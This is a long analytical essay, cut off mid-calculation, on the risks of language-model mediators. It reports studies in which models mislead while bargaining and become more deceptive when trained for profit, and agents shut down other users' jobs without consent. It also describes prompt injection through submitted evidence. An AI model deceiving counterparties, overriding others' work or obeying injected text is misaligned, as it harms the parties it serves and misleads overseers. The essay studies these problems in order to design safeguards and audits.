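A mediator needs each side's priorities to find trades, and the simplest way to get them is to ask. Some designs assume the answers are true. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes an AI mediator that unites groups around compromise texts and already has everyone's ideal text.

In a real dispute, a party who knows how the mediator will use the answers has a reason to change them. Adjusted Winner, a rule designed by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor for dividing things between two people, shows how this works. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, describe its two steps:

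1. Each side divides 100 points among the issues, and whoever puts more points on an issue wins it.
2. If one side is now ahead on points, it gives up shares of what it won until the scores are equal. It starts with the issue where its own points exceed the other side's by the smallest ratio.

If both sides are honest, the rule gives them equal scores, neither would prefer the other's share, and no other deal would help one side without hurting the other. Scholars have recommended the rule for divorces and border conflicts, and New York University patented it.

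With honest reports, the contractor wins the payment, the client keeps the review, and each gets 70 points. Now suppose the client falsely reports 60 points on the payment and 40 on the review. Each side still wins the same issue, but on paper the contractor leads by 70 to 40. The rule therefore moves a share *s* of the payment to the client:

70(1 − *s*) = 40 + 60*s*, so *s* = 30/130, or about 23 percent

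The review is really worth 70 to the client, and 23 percent of the payment adds about 7. The client's true score rises to about 77, and the contractor's falls to about 54.

| Client's report (payment / review) | Client's true score | Contractor's true score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 70 (honest) | 70 | 70 |
| 60 / 40 | 77 | 54 |
| 69 / 31 | 78 | 50 |
| 71 / 29 | 21 | 50 |

In the last row, the client outbids the contractor for the payment but loses the review, which matters more to the client. The most profitable lie is very close to a disastrous one, so the client needs to know the contractor's numbers to lie safely. But a client who overreaches can still reject the deal and go to court, which is worth 56, so the same right to walk away that protects honest parties also makes lying less risky.

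The contractor has some protection too. Aziz and colleagues point out that an honest party always gets at least half of its points, whatever the other side reports. If both sides lie, both can get less than half. Suppose the contractor reports 40 on the payment and 60 on the review, while the client reports the reverse. Each then wins the issue it cares less about and scores 30.

People can also game an election over draft statements. In the earlier voting-age example, an instant runoff would choose statement A. If one of B's two supporters falsely ranks C first, B drops out instead of C, and C then beats A by 3 to 2, which gives that voter their second choice instead of their last. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule with three or more possible winners can be gamed in some election, unless it relies on chance or lets one voter decide. In *Do Large Language Model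 Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed 600 small elections to test whether models can find ballots that game the result, but they reported only baselines. One baseline, a random ballot, improves the voter's result in 22 percent of the elections that can be gamed.

### Do models misreport?

Many disputants will soon have their own model answer the mediator's questions. Whether it answers truthfully seems to depend a good deal on the rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports experiments in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked employers, high schools or nurseries under five matching rules. The models nearly always gave their true ranking under two rules where a false ranking can never help. People were honest less often in comparable experiments with one of these rules, deferred acceptance.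 The models often misreported under the "Boston" rule, which rewards tactical rankings.

However, parties may lie even when a rule gives them no reason to. Under a third rule, where lying can't help, Gemini was typically honest only 70 to 90 percent of the time.

Bargaining rewards bluffing, and models routinely mislead when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, haggled over goods such as rice and soap. GPT-5.2, one of the five, scored honesty from 0 to 4 for whichever agent knew both sides' price limits, where 2 means withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They seldom told outright lies but often made misleading claims, such as calling an inflated price fair.

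Models acting as buyers also sometimes pose as smaller customers than they are. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), some buyers had private information that would lead them to order more than others. They posed as buyers who would order less about 14 percent of the time, apparently to avoid paying more. The reverse happened about 1 percent of the time.

These lies often gain little. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive made bidding agents lie more but did not help them win more often. A bluff can also prevent a good deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation with a false claim about costs where the seller rejected a final price that would have left both sides better off.

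Training can make deception more profitable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible from each deal, without rewarding it for deceiving. As a buyer, it moved the price in its own favor by about 45 percent of the total gain available, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price was more than the goods were worth to the buyer. A company that trains its own negotiator may therefore be a harder opponent for a mediator than tests of ordinary models suggest.

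### Making lies less profitable

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can ensure that honesty is always in each party's interest and still secure every worthwhile deal. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* cites earlier work which found that bonuses for honesty could not, at a reasonable cost, overcome people's inclination to misstate what a deal is worth to them, at least in the short term.

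A designer can still measure how much a lie would gain. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a measure called regret, which is the most a party could gain by misreporting while everyone else's report stays the same:

regret = (true score after the best possible lie) − (true score after an honest report)

The client's regret under Adjusted Winner is about 8 points, because the best whole-number lie raises the client's score from 70 to 78. A designer could compare several rules and choose one with low regret. But An and Du warn that a search can miss the best lie, making a rule look safer than it is. Someone who tried only the 60–40 report would put the client's regret at about 7. With a dozen issues instead of two, the error could be much larger.

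The mediator can also check priorities indirectly, for example by asking the client to choose between two complete deals and comparing the choice with the points the client reported. It should be slow to treat a mismatch as a lie, because people may change their minds during a negotiation or may not have known exactly what they wanted at the start. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to restate their priorities after the refund dispute, the new answers correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58).

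### Arguing with the mediator instead of the other party

A party can be honest about its priorities and still mislead the mediator about the facts. This matters most when the mediator judges fairness by what each party could get without a deal.

Suppose the mediator proposes terms that leave the contractor and the client equally better off than in court. If the contractor has an 80 percent chance of winning in court, the client should pay 80 percent of the bill and keep the review, which leaves each side 20 points ahead. Now suppose the contractor persuades the mediator that the chance is 95 percent. The value of going to court then appears to rise from 36 points to 46.5 for the contractor and fall from 56 to 51.5 for the client. Under the same rule, the client would now pay 95 percent. On a bill of 10,000, the contractor gains 1,500 from the exaggeration, even though the mediator applied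 the same rule to both sides.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, especially o4-mini, claimed to have alternatives that didn't exist when they bargained. In *EvoEmo* (2025), seller agents selected for getting high prices used psychological pressure and mild deception, which can include inventing another buyer.

A party can also sway a model without making a false claim, by being persistent or citing a prestigious source. Research on sycophancy showed that models often abandon a correct answer when a user simply insists on a different one. A party can exploit this by repeating a rejected demand every few messages. Citing an authority is less reliable. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, a more prestigious source changed many financial decisions but hardly any judgments about legal cases.

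A language model receives both evidence and instructions as text, so a party can include instructions to the model in a document submitted as evidence. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model may follow these instructions, whereas a human mediator who found an order addressed to them in an invoice would ignore it and probably trust the sender less.

The best-known evidence from negotiation comes from a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran about 120,000 negotiations between these agents, all based on GPT-4o mini. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. The person who wrote its instructions reported working for a company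 that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

The opposing agents rated this agent among the worst 4 percent to deal with, and it didn't win overall because the competition also counted those ratings. The winner prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing its plans to the other side. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and still claimed more value than 93 percent of its rivals. But a party to a one-time dispute may not care how the other side rates the experience.

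Ordinary negotiating style also affected the results. Agents instructed to be warmer reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from the deals they made. A mediator that judges a proposal partly by how confidently a party defends it would increase the dominant agents' advantage.

GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and the agents in the competition were negotiators rather than mediators, so a current mediator may resist injected text better, but it would be unwise to rely on that. One copy of the model could read the documents and fill in a fixed form with the sums, dates and promises they contain. Hidden instructions can do less damage if this copy can't read caucus notes or send messages. Each party could then check the form against the other side's documents, except for anything submitted in confidence.

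A simple rule could limit the effect of persistence. Before revising a proposal, the mediator has to record the new fact or change in priorities that justifies the revision. If a party has only repeated a demand more forcefully, the proposal stays as it was.

### What the other side said in caucus

The most useful secret to learn about the other party is usually the least it would accept. If the client learned that the contractor would take anything worth more than 36 points, the client could keep the review and offer slightly more than half the bill. The contractor would barely do better than in court, and the client would get almost 85 points instead of the 70 from the original trade. If the client learned how the contractor had divided the 100 points, it could also choose a safe lie under Adjusted Winner.

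A party that knows the other side's limit can still bargain badly. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues told only one model both sides' limits, the other model got more of the gains in every case. For example, when a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, the buyer took 70 percent. The informed models conceded too much to their opponents' ambitious opening offers. Leaks are still a concern, because a person may bargain better with the same information, and the trained buyer's largest gains came when it knew the seller's limit.

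The most obvious way a model can leak confidential information is by repeating it. *MuPPET* (2026) tested assistants in group conversations where they had access to sensitive information about their users. Every model disclosed some of it in a substantial fraction of the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked least, followed by GPT-5.5, while even the better of the small open models leaked more than half the time. A mediator that moves from caucus to joint session with access to all its notes could leak in the same way, though the test measured the models' default behavior, and a mediator would have strict instructions on confidentiality.

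Such instructions don't stop subtler leaks. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a short story. The word never appeared, but a reader shown two stories could pick the one written with that word in mind up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For example, a model whose secret was "violin" described a slender wooden instrument with strings. The smallest models didn't leak this way, so a more capable mediator may be worse at keeping secrets.

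In a mediation, the equivalent would be a model that knows the contractor is close to bankruptcy and keeps telling the client how helpful a quick payment would be. The client might well guess that the contractor is in financial trouble.

A model's ordinary replies can also leak confidential numbers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether software could infer a confidential value from such replies after learning from replies written with other values. Three models were especially leaky, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the software needed only 200 to 400 example secrets to reach its best performance. A person in a single dispute could not collect that many, but a company that uses the same mediator every day might.

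A party can also uncover the other side's secret limit by asking the mediator a series of questions. Suppose the client asks whether the contractor would accept 5,000 of the 10,000 bill, then raises or lowers the figure after each answer. Each answer may seem helpful, and none states the contractor's limit, but five truthful answers narrow it to a range of about 300.

The mediator should therefore refuse to say what the other side would accept. It can instead put the same proposal to both sides and ask each for a private yes or no. If both say yes, they have a deal. Otherwise, the mediator announces only that there is no deal, so a party who said no doesn't learn whether the other said yes.

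Keeping the caucuses separate in the software also helps. The copy of the model that writes to the client should not have the contractor's confidential notes, so that it can't leak them. Ordinary code could combine both sides' priorities and pass on only a proposed deal. Even the proposal reveals something, since a client who is offered the review in exchange for full payment can guess that the contractor cares more about the money. A mediator can't find trades without some leakage. It can reduce the leakage by sometimes blurring its recommendations, as in the model by Hörner and colleagues, but it will then miss some good deals.

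Confidential information can also reach people outside the dispute. In December 2026, Kim warned in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement, mediation* that parties may put case files and settlement proposals into commercial AI tools that nobody has vetted. The provider may keep the data, and the party may accidentally lose attorney-client privilege, the legal protection for what clients tell their lawyers. An online marketplace that runs its own mediator would also be tempted to use its caucus records, which would show how little its customers are willing to accept.

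### When the owner does the steering

A mediator's owner can bias it without favoring either party. Suppose the company earns a fee for each settlement and trains its model to produce as many as possible. If one more push makes the contractor give way 40 percent of the time and the client only 10 percent, the training will reward pushing the contractor. The mediator would then regularly press the contractor, who has the worse alternative to settling, and its settlement rate would look excellent.

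No experiment has tested this directly in mediation, but related ones suggest it. The bargaining agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained and the sellers in *EvoEmo* became more deceptive or manipulative when the only goal was a better price. Some of the simulated mediators that Wei and colleagues studied learned to end conversations with superficial agreements. A reward for settlement differs from a reward for profit, but neither penalizes the model for how it gets the result.

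An owner can also favor one side deliberately. A marketplace that earns more from sellers could instruct its mediator to remind buyers, but not sellers, how slow and expensive court is. Every statement could be true, and the buyer would never see the instruction.

A model with a stake in the outcome may slant its advice even when asked to be honest. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models advise someone who needed to estimate a number between 0 and 1. Only the model knew the number, and its instructions said that it would do best if the estimate were too high by a fixed amount. The models typically reported the true number plus exactly that amount. The results were almost the same whether the researchers told the models to maximize their payoff or stressed honesty.

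Suppose a mediator with a similar stake told a client what a court would probably award. On a scale from 0 to 10,000, the second-largest stake in the experiment would raise an honest estimate from 5,000 to 5,800. A client who knew about the stake could subtract the 800, but one who didn't would probably overpay. This is only a rough guide, because advising on a single number is much simpler than mediating. Models with no stake reported the number accurately, which suggests that removing the stake would work better than adding a line about honesty.

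How much a mediator could gain by steering the parties depends on how easily models change people's minds. In the experiments described earlier, AI facilitators, a sycophantic chatbot and the Habermas Machine all shifted people's views or choices by modest amounts, but none was trying to get one party to accept worse terms. A mediator would have some advantages over these systems, since it may talk to a party for hours and know exactly what that party fears. But people probably resist more when their own money is at stake. A fair test would pay participants according to the deals they get and secretly instruct some mediators to favor one side.

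The owner should adopt the flat fee and settlement-neutral training suggested earlier. It should also tell both parties who pays for the service and show them the mediator's instructions. A human mediator has to disclose a financial interest, and there is little reason to hold a company to a lower standard. Parties should also have time to take a proposed settlement to someone outside the service before they sign.

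Publishing the instructions can help a party work out how to exploit the rule. But the client's best lie under Adjusted Winner depended on the contractor's numbers as well as the rule. An owner can therefore publish the rule, which makes it harder for the owner to steer the parties secretly, and keep each party's answers secret, so that the other party isn't told exactly which lie would help.

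## Mediators between software agents

If the contractor and the client each handed their dispute to a software agent, the two agents could negotiate a settlement overnight. They might still need a mediator, because agents acting for different people can miss good deals, reach a deadlock, or damage something their owners share, and one owner may have a better agent than the other.

### When one side has the better agent

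Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. Each agent worked from a short interview with the employee it represented, and nobody intervened once trading began. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

In two parallel runs, which did not lead to real exchanges, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of 12 to 13 percent of the average price of about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

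The people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and 11 of the 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other preferred their Haiku deals. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't significantly change prices. The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the gap between weaker and stronger agents could be larger among strangers with more at stake.

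In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to houses. They compared pairs of unequal strength with pairs in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. Sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14 percent less, and buyers with one paid 1 to 2 percent more. The average sale was over $1.4 million, so property must dominate these figures. The weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, are also now very old.

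Weak agents also broke their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a price above the buyer's budget about 12 percent of the time. Some buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. A mediator could end such a deadlock with the private yes-or-no question described earlier.

Agents can also miss joint gains even when they know what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood it but did not reliably use it to make good trades, and the final deals depended more on the opening offers than on what each side valued. Making agents state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the deals more efficient.

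This is a good argument for a third party. Software given both the contractor's and the client's point values can calculate the 70–70 trade, regardless of either agent's opening offer. But each agent could still misreport its owner's priorities, and a stronger agent might also be better at misreporting. The need for a mediator may also shrink as models improve, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off.

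### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

Agents can interfere with one another even when they aren't bargaining. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two, without seeing one another's choices. When news of a success at the larger service led all nine to choose it, they finished six jobs and left the smaller service unused. If they had known the capacities and randomized as game theory recommends, they would have finished about 7.3 jobs on average. A coordinator could get eight jobs done by sending six agents to the larger service and two to the smaller, and could draw lots to decide which agent waits.

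*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent serving every user with a team in which each user has their own agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five recent models. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. For the computing budget and the code queue, the figures are shares of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up their slot got a new one.

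| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, with shared food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

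The teams failed in different ways. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the clinic, better instructions fixed the problem. The teams did better than the single agent when Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call.

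The single agent in these experiments is not a mediator, because it decides for everyone and no user can refuse the result. Paliskara and colleagues came closer to a mediator when they added a "team lead" to the computing teams while each user kept their own agent. Even a lead that could only give advice improved the results at every team size.

But they scored the total value of the work, which can be high even when some individuals are treated badly. Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference. A lead that maximizes the total has a reason to sacrifice the users whose work is valued least. Owners would also have a reason to exaggerate the urgency of their jobs.

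### A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it

Suppose the contractor has promised to cut the bill and the client has promised to soften the review. Each would rather break their own promise while the other keeps theirs. Each gets 3 points if both keep their promises and 1 if both break them. If only one breaks their promise, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets more by breaking its promise, whether the other agent keeps its own (5 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). Two self-interested agents will therefore both break their promises and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping them.

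Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied a mediator that can act on a player's behalf. It announces a plan in advance, and each player decides whether to delegate the choice to it. In this case the plan has two rules:

- If both players delegate, the mediator keeps both promises.
- If only one delegates, the mediator breaks that player's promise.

The table shows the contractor's points first and the client's second.

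| | Client keeps promise | Client breaks promise | Client delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contractor keeps promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Contractor breaks promise** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Contractor delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players delegate, each gets 3. A player who leaves to break the promise gets 1, because the mediator then breaks the other player's promise too. Delegating is never worse than breaking the promise, and it is better if the other player also delegates. If the mediator instead kept a lone delegator's promise, the player who left would get 5, and nobody could safely delegate.

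This arrangement resembles an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. Tennenholtz explains in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that the mediator can't force anyone to use it, but players must be able to rely on it to follow the plan. Unlike with an ordinary mediator, a player who delegates to it can't reject the result afterward.

The word "strong" in the title means that no group of players can all do better by abandoning the plan together. This is harder to achieve with many players. For games where all players are in the same position, Tennenholtz reports that a plan can withstand any group of up to *k* players if *k*! divides the number of players. With 120 players, for example, an efficient plan exists that no group of five or fewer would want to leave, because 5! is 120.

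The plan doesn't guarantee cooperation. A player who expects the other side to break its promise gets a payoff of 1 whether it delegates or not, so both sides could decline to delegate.

The same plan can also help two parties at the expense of a third. If the players are two shops and "keeping the promise" means keeping prices high, the mediator treats the shops identically but runs a cartel against their customers. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) warns that the infrastructure that lets AI agents and platforms improve pricing can also help them coordinate tacitly.

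### Language models choose their own mediator

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, were the first to test this kind of mediator with language models. They used four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off:

- a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs;
- a public goods game, in which three players can each pay into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally;
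- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points and ran every combination of models three times. With no outside help, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always made the selfish choice.

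Each player wrote a plan for what the mediator should do, depending on how many players delegated to it. The players voted for every plan they approved of, and the plan with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each player could then delegate to the winning mediator or act alone. Models tend to prefer their own text, which could have split the vote, but outside the public goods game at least one plan had every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time.

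Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with three alternatives. Players could sign contracts that set payments for particular actions, play repeatedly with the same partners, or play with new partners who could see their record. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone is selfish and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

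| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts scored higher than mediation at first, almost entirely because of the public goods game, where mediation scored 0.47 and contracts 0.88. Across the three two-player games, mediation averaged 0.77 and contracts 0.78. One likely reason is that a plan that needs everyone can fail if a single player doesn't delegate. If each player independently delegates 80 percent of the time, two players will both delegate 64 percent of the time, but three will all delegate only 51 percent of the time.

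Weaker models were often the holdouts. GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation, while Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 0.87. Sometimes GPT-4o worked out which choice was best but then randomized to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts also need something the players can pay each other with, and a parent can't easily be compensated for a lost weekend with a child. A delegation mediator needs no payments. But these games had only a few possible actions, and every player knew all the payoffs, so the mediator never had to find out what anyone wanted.

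### A plan that anyone can check

The plan for the contractor and the client covers three cases: both delegate, only the contractor does, or only the client does. Anyone can check whether it treats them equally by swapping their names and seeing if any rule changes.

A mediator's owner who favors the contractor could change one rule so that the mediator keeps the client's promise when only the client delegates. The contractor could then get 5 points by not delegating and breaking its promise, while a client who did the same would get 1. The plan may still look fair because each side gets 3 points when both delegate, but swapping the two names would reveal the difference. This bias can't arise in CoopEval, because the mediator is told only how many players have delegated and takes the same action for all of them.

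Nobody can check a conversational mediator this way, because there is no complete list of cases to read. A language model can respond differently to each wording of a complaint. Even if its instructions treat both parties alike, the model may apply them unequally.

A plan can pass the check and still be unfair. A rule that always accepts the first workable offer applies equally to both sides, but it rewards the faster agent. Somebody also has to decide what counts as keeping a promise. If the client posts a review that is only slightly softer, a fixed plan needs a definition of "softer" or someone to judge whether the review qualifies. The plan is useful once the parties know what they have agreed to do, but they usually need a conversation to work that out.

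### Letting a model draft and a fixed rule carry out

Some designs combine the two by having language models write the terms and ordinary code apply them. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tried this in a simulated market where 18 agents, all using DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. An agent could cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. The agents proposed and voted on a plan for the mediator at the start, then decided for each trade whether to delegate to it. When both sides delegated, code applied the plan and neither could cheat.

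As the market ran, Ng and Shen added up to 16 agents that always cheated. Honest agents still earned 29 percent more with the mediator than when they could only send messages, and this was the best result of the eight arrangements. Contracts, which had done well in CoopEval, did worse than messages alone. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they made less than a quarter as many trades.

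Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so luck may have strongly affected the results. They also tested the mediator against six attacks by cleverer saboteurs. The most damaging attack cut honest agents' earnings by 13 percent, but another raised them by 14 percent. If attempted sabotage can appear to help that much, more runs are needed before anyone relies on the 29 percent lead.

The mediator also did nothing about unequal bargaining strength. One of its possible actions, "execute_fair", completes a trade on whatever terms the proposer offered. This prevents cheating, but an agent that agrees to sell a $65 bike for $38 still gets $38.

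In the system that Briman and colleagues simulated, language models help draft a compromise between two groups, the members vote, and a fixed rule decides who moves to the new text. A formula also sets the target for the compromise. It weights each group by its size, so a group of nine has three times as much influence as a group of three. A small group may well object to that, but it can see the rule. If a model favored larger groups while drafting, the small group would have trouble proving it.

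A fixed rule can also govern a single step. In the shared bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, agents often placed the order before another user's request had reached them. The researchers reran failed cases with code that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the cases were rerun without the change. Letting only a lead agent check out barely helped (47 percent).

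A language model could talk to the contractor's and the client's agents and draft the terms, which the two owners could then approve. Code would then release the payment and post the revised review together, or do neither. This would protect both sides from broken promises, but the code would enforce a biased draft as reliably as a fair one. The owners' approval is a weak safeguard if they rely on their agents to judge the draft, since the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market did not notice that they were getting worse deals.

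## How to audit a mediator's neutrality

An auditor can check a language model mediator for bias by running the same dispute twice, swapping the parties the second time, and comparing the results. Nobody can rerun a session with a human mediator this way. Someone who gets a poor deal from mediation can't tell whether the mediator was biased against them, because they never see how it would have treated the other party in their place.

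### The symmetry condition

Let *d* be a dispute, including everything the mediator receives about it, and let *M*(*d*) be what the mediator does in response, such as the terms it proposes. Let *s* exchange the parties in some respect that shouldn't matter, such as their names. An impartial mediator satisfies this condition:

*M*(*s*(*d*)) = *s*(*M*(*d*))

Swapping the parties before mediation should give the same result as swapping them in the settlement afterward. Suppose Ana is a contractor, Ben is her client, and the mediator proposes that Ben pay Ana 8,000 of a 10,000 bill. If the auditor makes Ben the contractor and Ana the client and changes nothing else, the mediator should propose that Ana pay Ben 8,000, because the payment should depend on the contractor's case and not on who the contractor is.

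Basu and Chakraborty used a simpler condition for decisions about one person: an irrelevant change should not alter the decision. A mediator's proposal concerns two people, so if their names are swapped in the description of the dispute, the names should also be swapped in the proposal, and nothing else should change.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so no real mediator satisfies the equation in every run. The equation has to hold for the probability of each proposal instead. If the mediator proposes 8,000 in 60 percent of runs before the exchange, it should do so in 60 percent of runs afterward.

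### What to exchange and what to record

An auditor can exchange several things in a party-swap test, and each exchange looks for a different bias.

| What the auditor exchanges | What stays the same | What a changed result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which account comes first | Both accounts, word for word | The mediator favors a position in the conversation |
| Names and other signs of identity | Roles, facts and order | The mediator favors or disfavors a group |
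| Writing style | The facts each party states | The mediator favors fluent or familiar prose |
| The model that argues for each party | The facts and documents | The mediator rewards the better advocate |

It is best to test each swap on its own before combining them, because their effects can interact. *When Order Matters*, a 2026 study of debates between three agents, found that an agent with a stronger model had 21 percentage points more influence on the group's answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last. An auditor who swapped the models and the speaking order together couldn't tell which had caused a change.

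Exchanging writing styles takes more care. A rewrite can easily add or lose a fact, so someone has to check each one. Exchanging roles is harder still, because a buyer and a seller can't trade places when one has the goods and the other has the money. To test whether a marketplace's mediator favors sellers, the auditor needs mirror-image disputes, such as one where the seller can prove delivery and another where the buyer can prove a return. The auditor then has to judge whether the two proofs are equally strong.

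Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested what happens when one side has a better advocate. They took 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, had stronger and weaker models argue each side, and asked 20 language model configurations to pick a winner. The side with the stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on which model was judging. Part of that effect is legitimate, because a mediator should respond to a good argument, but two people with the same case shouldn't get very different terms because one paid for a better model.

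Above all, the auditor should record the proposed terms in money and, where the parties have divided 100 points among the issues as in Hale and Gratch's study, in points. The auditor should also record how often the mediator asks each party to concede something, how much of the conversation it gives each party, whether its tone differs between them, and whether it reveals to one side anything the other told it confidentially in caucus. These additional records can reveal selective facilitation even when the proposed terms look balanced.

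An auditor should check the mediator's summaries separately. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that, for most models, how much and how accurately a debate summary covered a speaker depended on when that person spoke. An auditor can list the points each party made and count how many appear in the mediator's summary, much as Tessler and colleagues estimated the minority's weight in the Habermas Machine's statements.

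People can't have the same dispute twice, so the auditor has two ways to run the test. The auditor can give the mediator a fixed transcript and compare only its next message or proposal, which isolates the mediator but misses anything that builds up over a conversation. Alternatively, the auditor can have models play the disputants for the whole dispute. Chen and colleagues ask each simulated party whether it accepts the final proposal, rejects it or is undecided, and why, which gives an auditor more to compare than the settlement rate.

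Simulated parties can be biased too. A model playing the client might concede more when the contractor speaks first, whatever the mediator does. The auditor should also run the same exchange without a mediator. If changing who speaks first moves the settlement by 200 without a mediator and by 500 with one, the mediator accounts for only about 300 of the 500.

### Separating bias from randomness

Suppose the mediator proposes an average payment of 8,000 when the contractor speaks first and 7,400 when the client does, and proposals from identical runs have a standard deviation of 500. If the auditor ran each version only once, the gap of 600 might be due to chance. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the gap is 500 × √(2/10), or about 224. The gap is 2.7 times that, so speaking order probably affects the proposal.

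When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. Randomness can easily look like bias, so they compared these rates with how consistently each model answered when it saw no arguments. They concluded that order usually had an effect well beyond ordinary variation.

That conclusion looks too strong for the steadiest models. In one configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time without arguments. Two such runs could disagree up to 15 percent of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11 percent of trials in which reversing the order changed its verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 97 percent consistent, the same calculation gives 6 percent, well below the 18 percent of verdicts that changed. Rerunning the same prompt, including the arguments, would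 have given a better baseline.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared each meaningful swap with 20 random word substitutions in the same part of the text. If a new name changes the result no more often than an irrelevant synonym does, the problem is instability rather than bias against the name.

### An example with 200 disputes

Suppose an auditor runs each of 200 disputes through the mediator twice, once with each party speaking first, and notes which party the proposed terms favor. In 140 disputes, the mediator favors the same party both times. In the other 60, the favored party changes because the mediator favors the first speaker in both runs (40 disputes) or the second speaker in both runs (20 disputes).

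If order gave neither position an advantage, the 60 changed results should split like coin tosses, with about 30 on each side. The standard deviation of such a split is √60 / 2, or 3.87, so:

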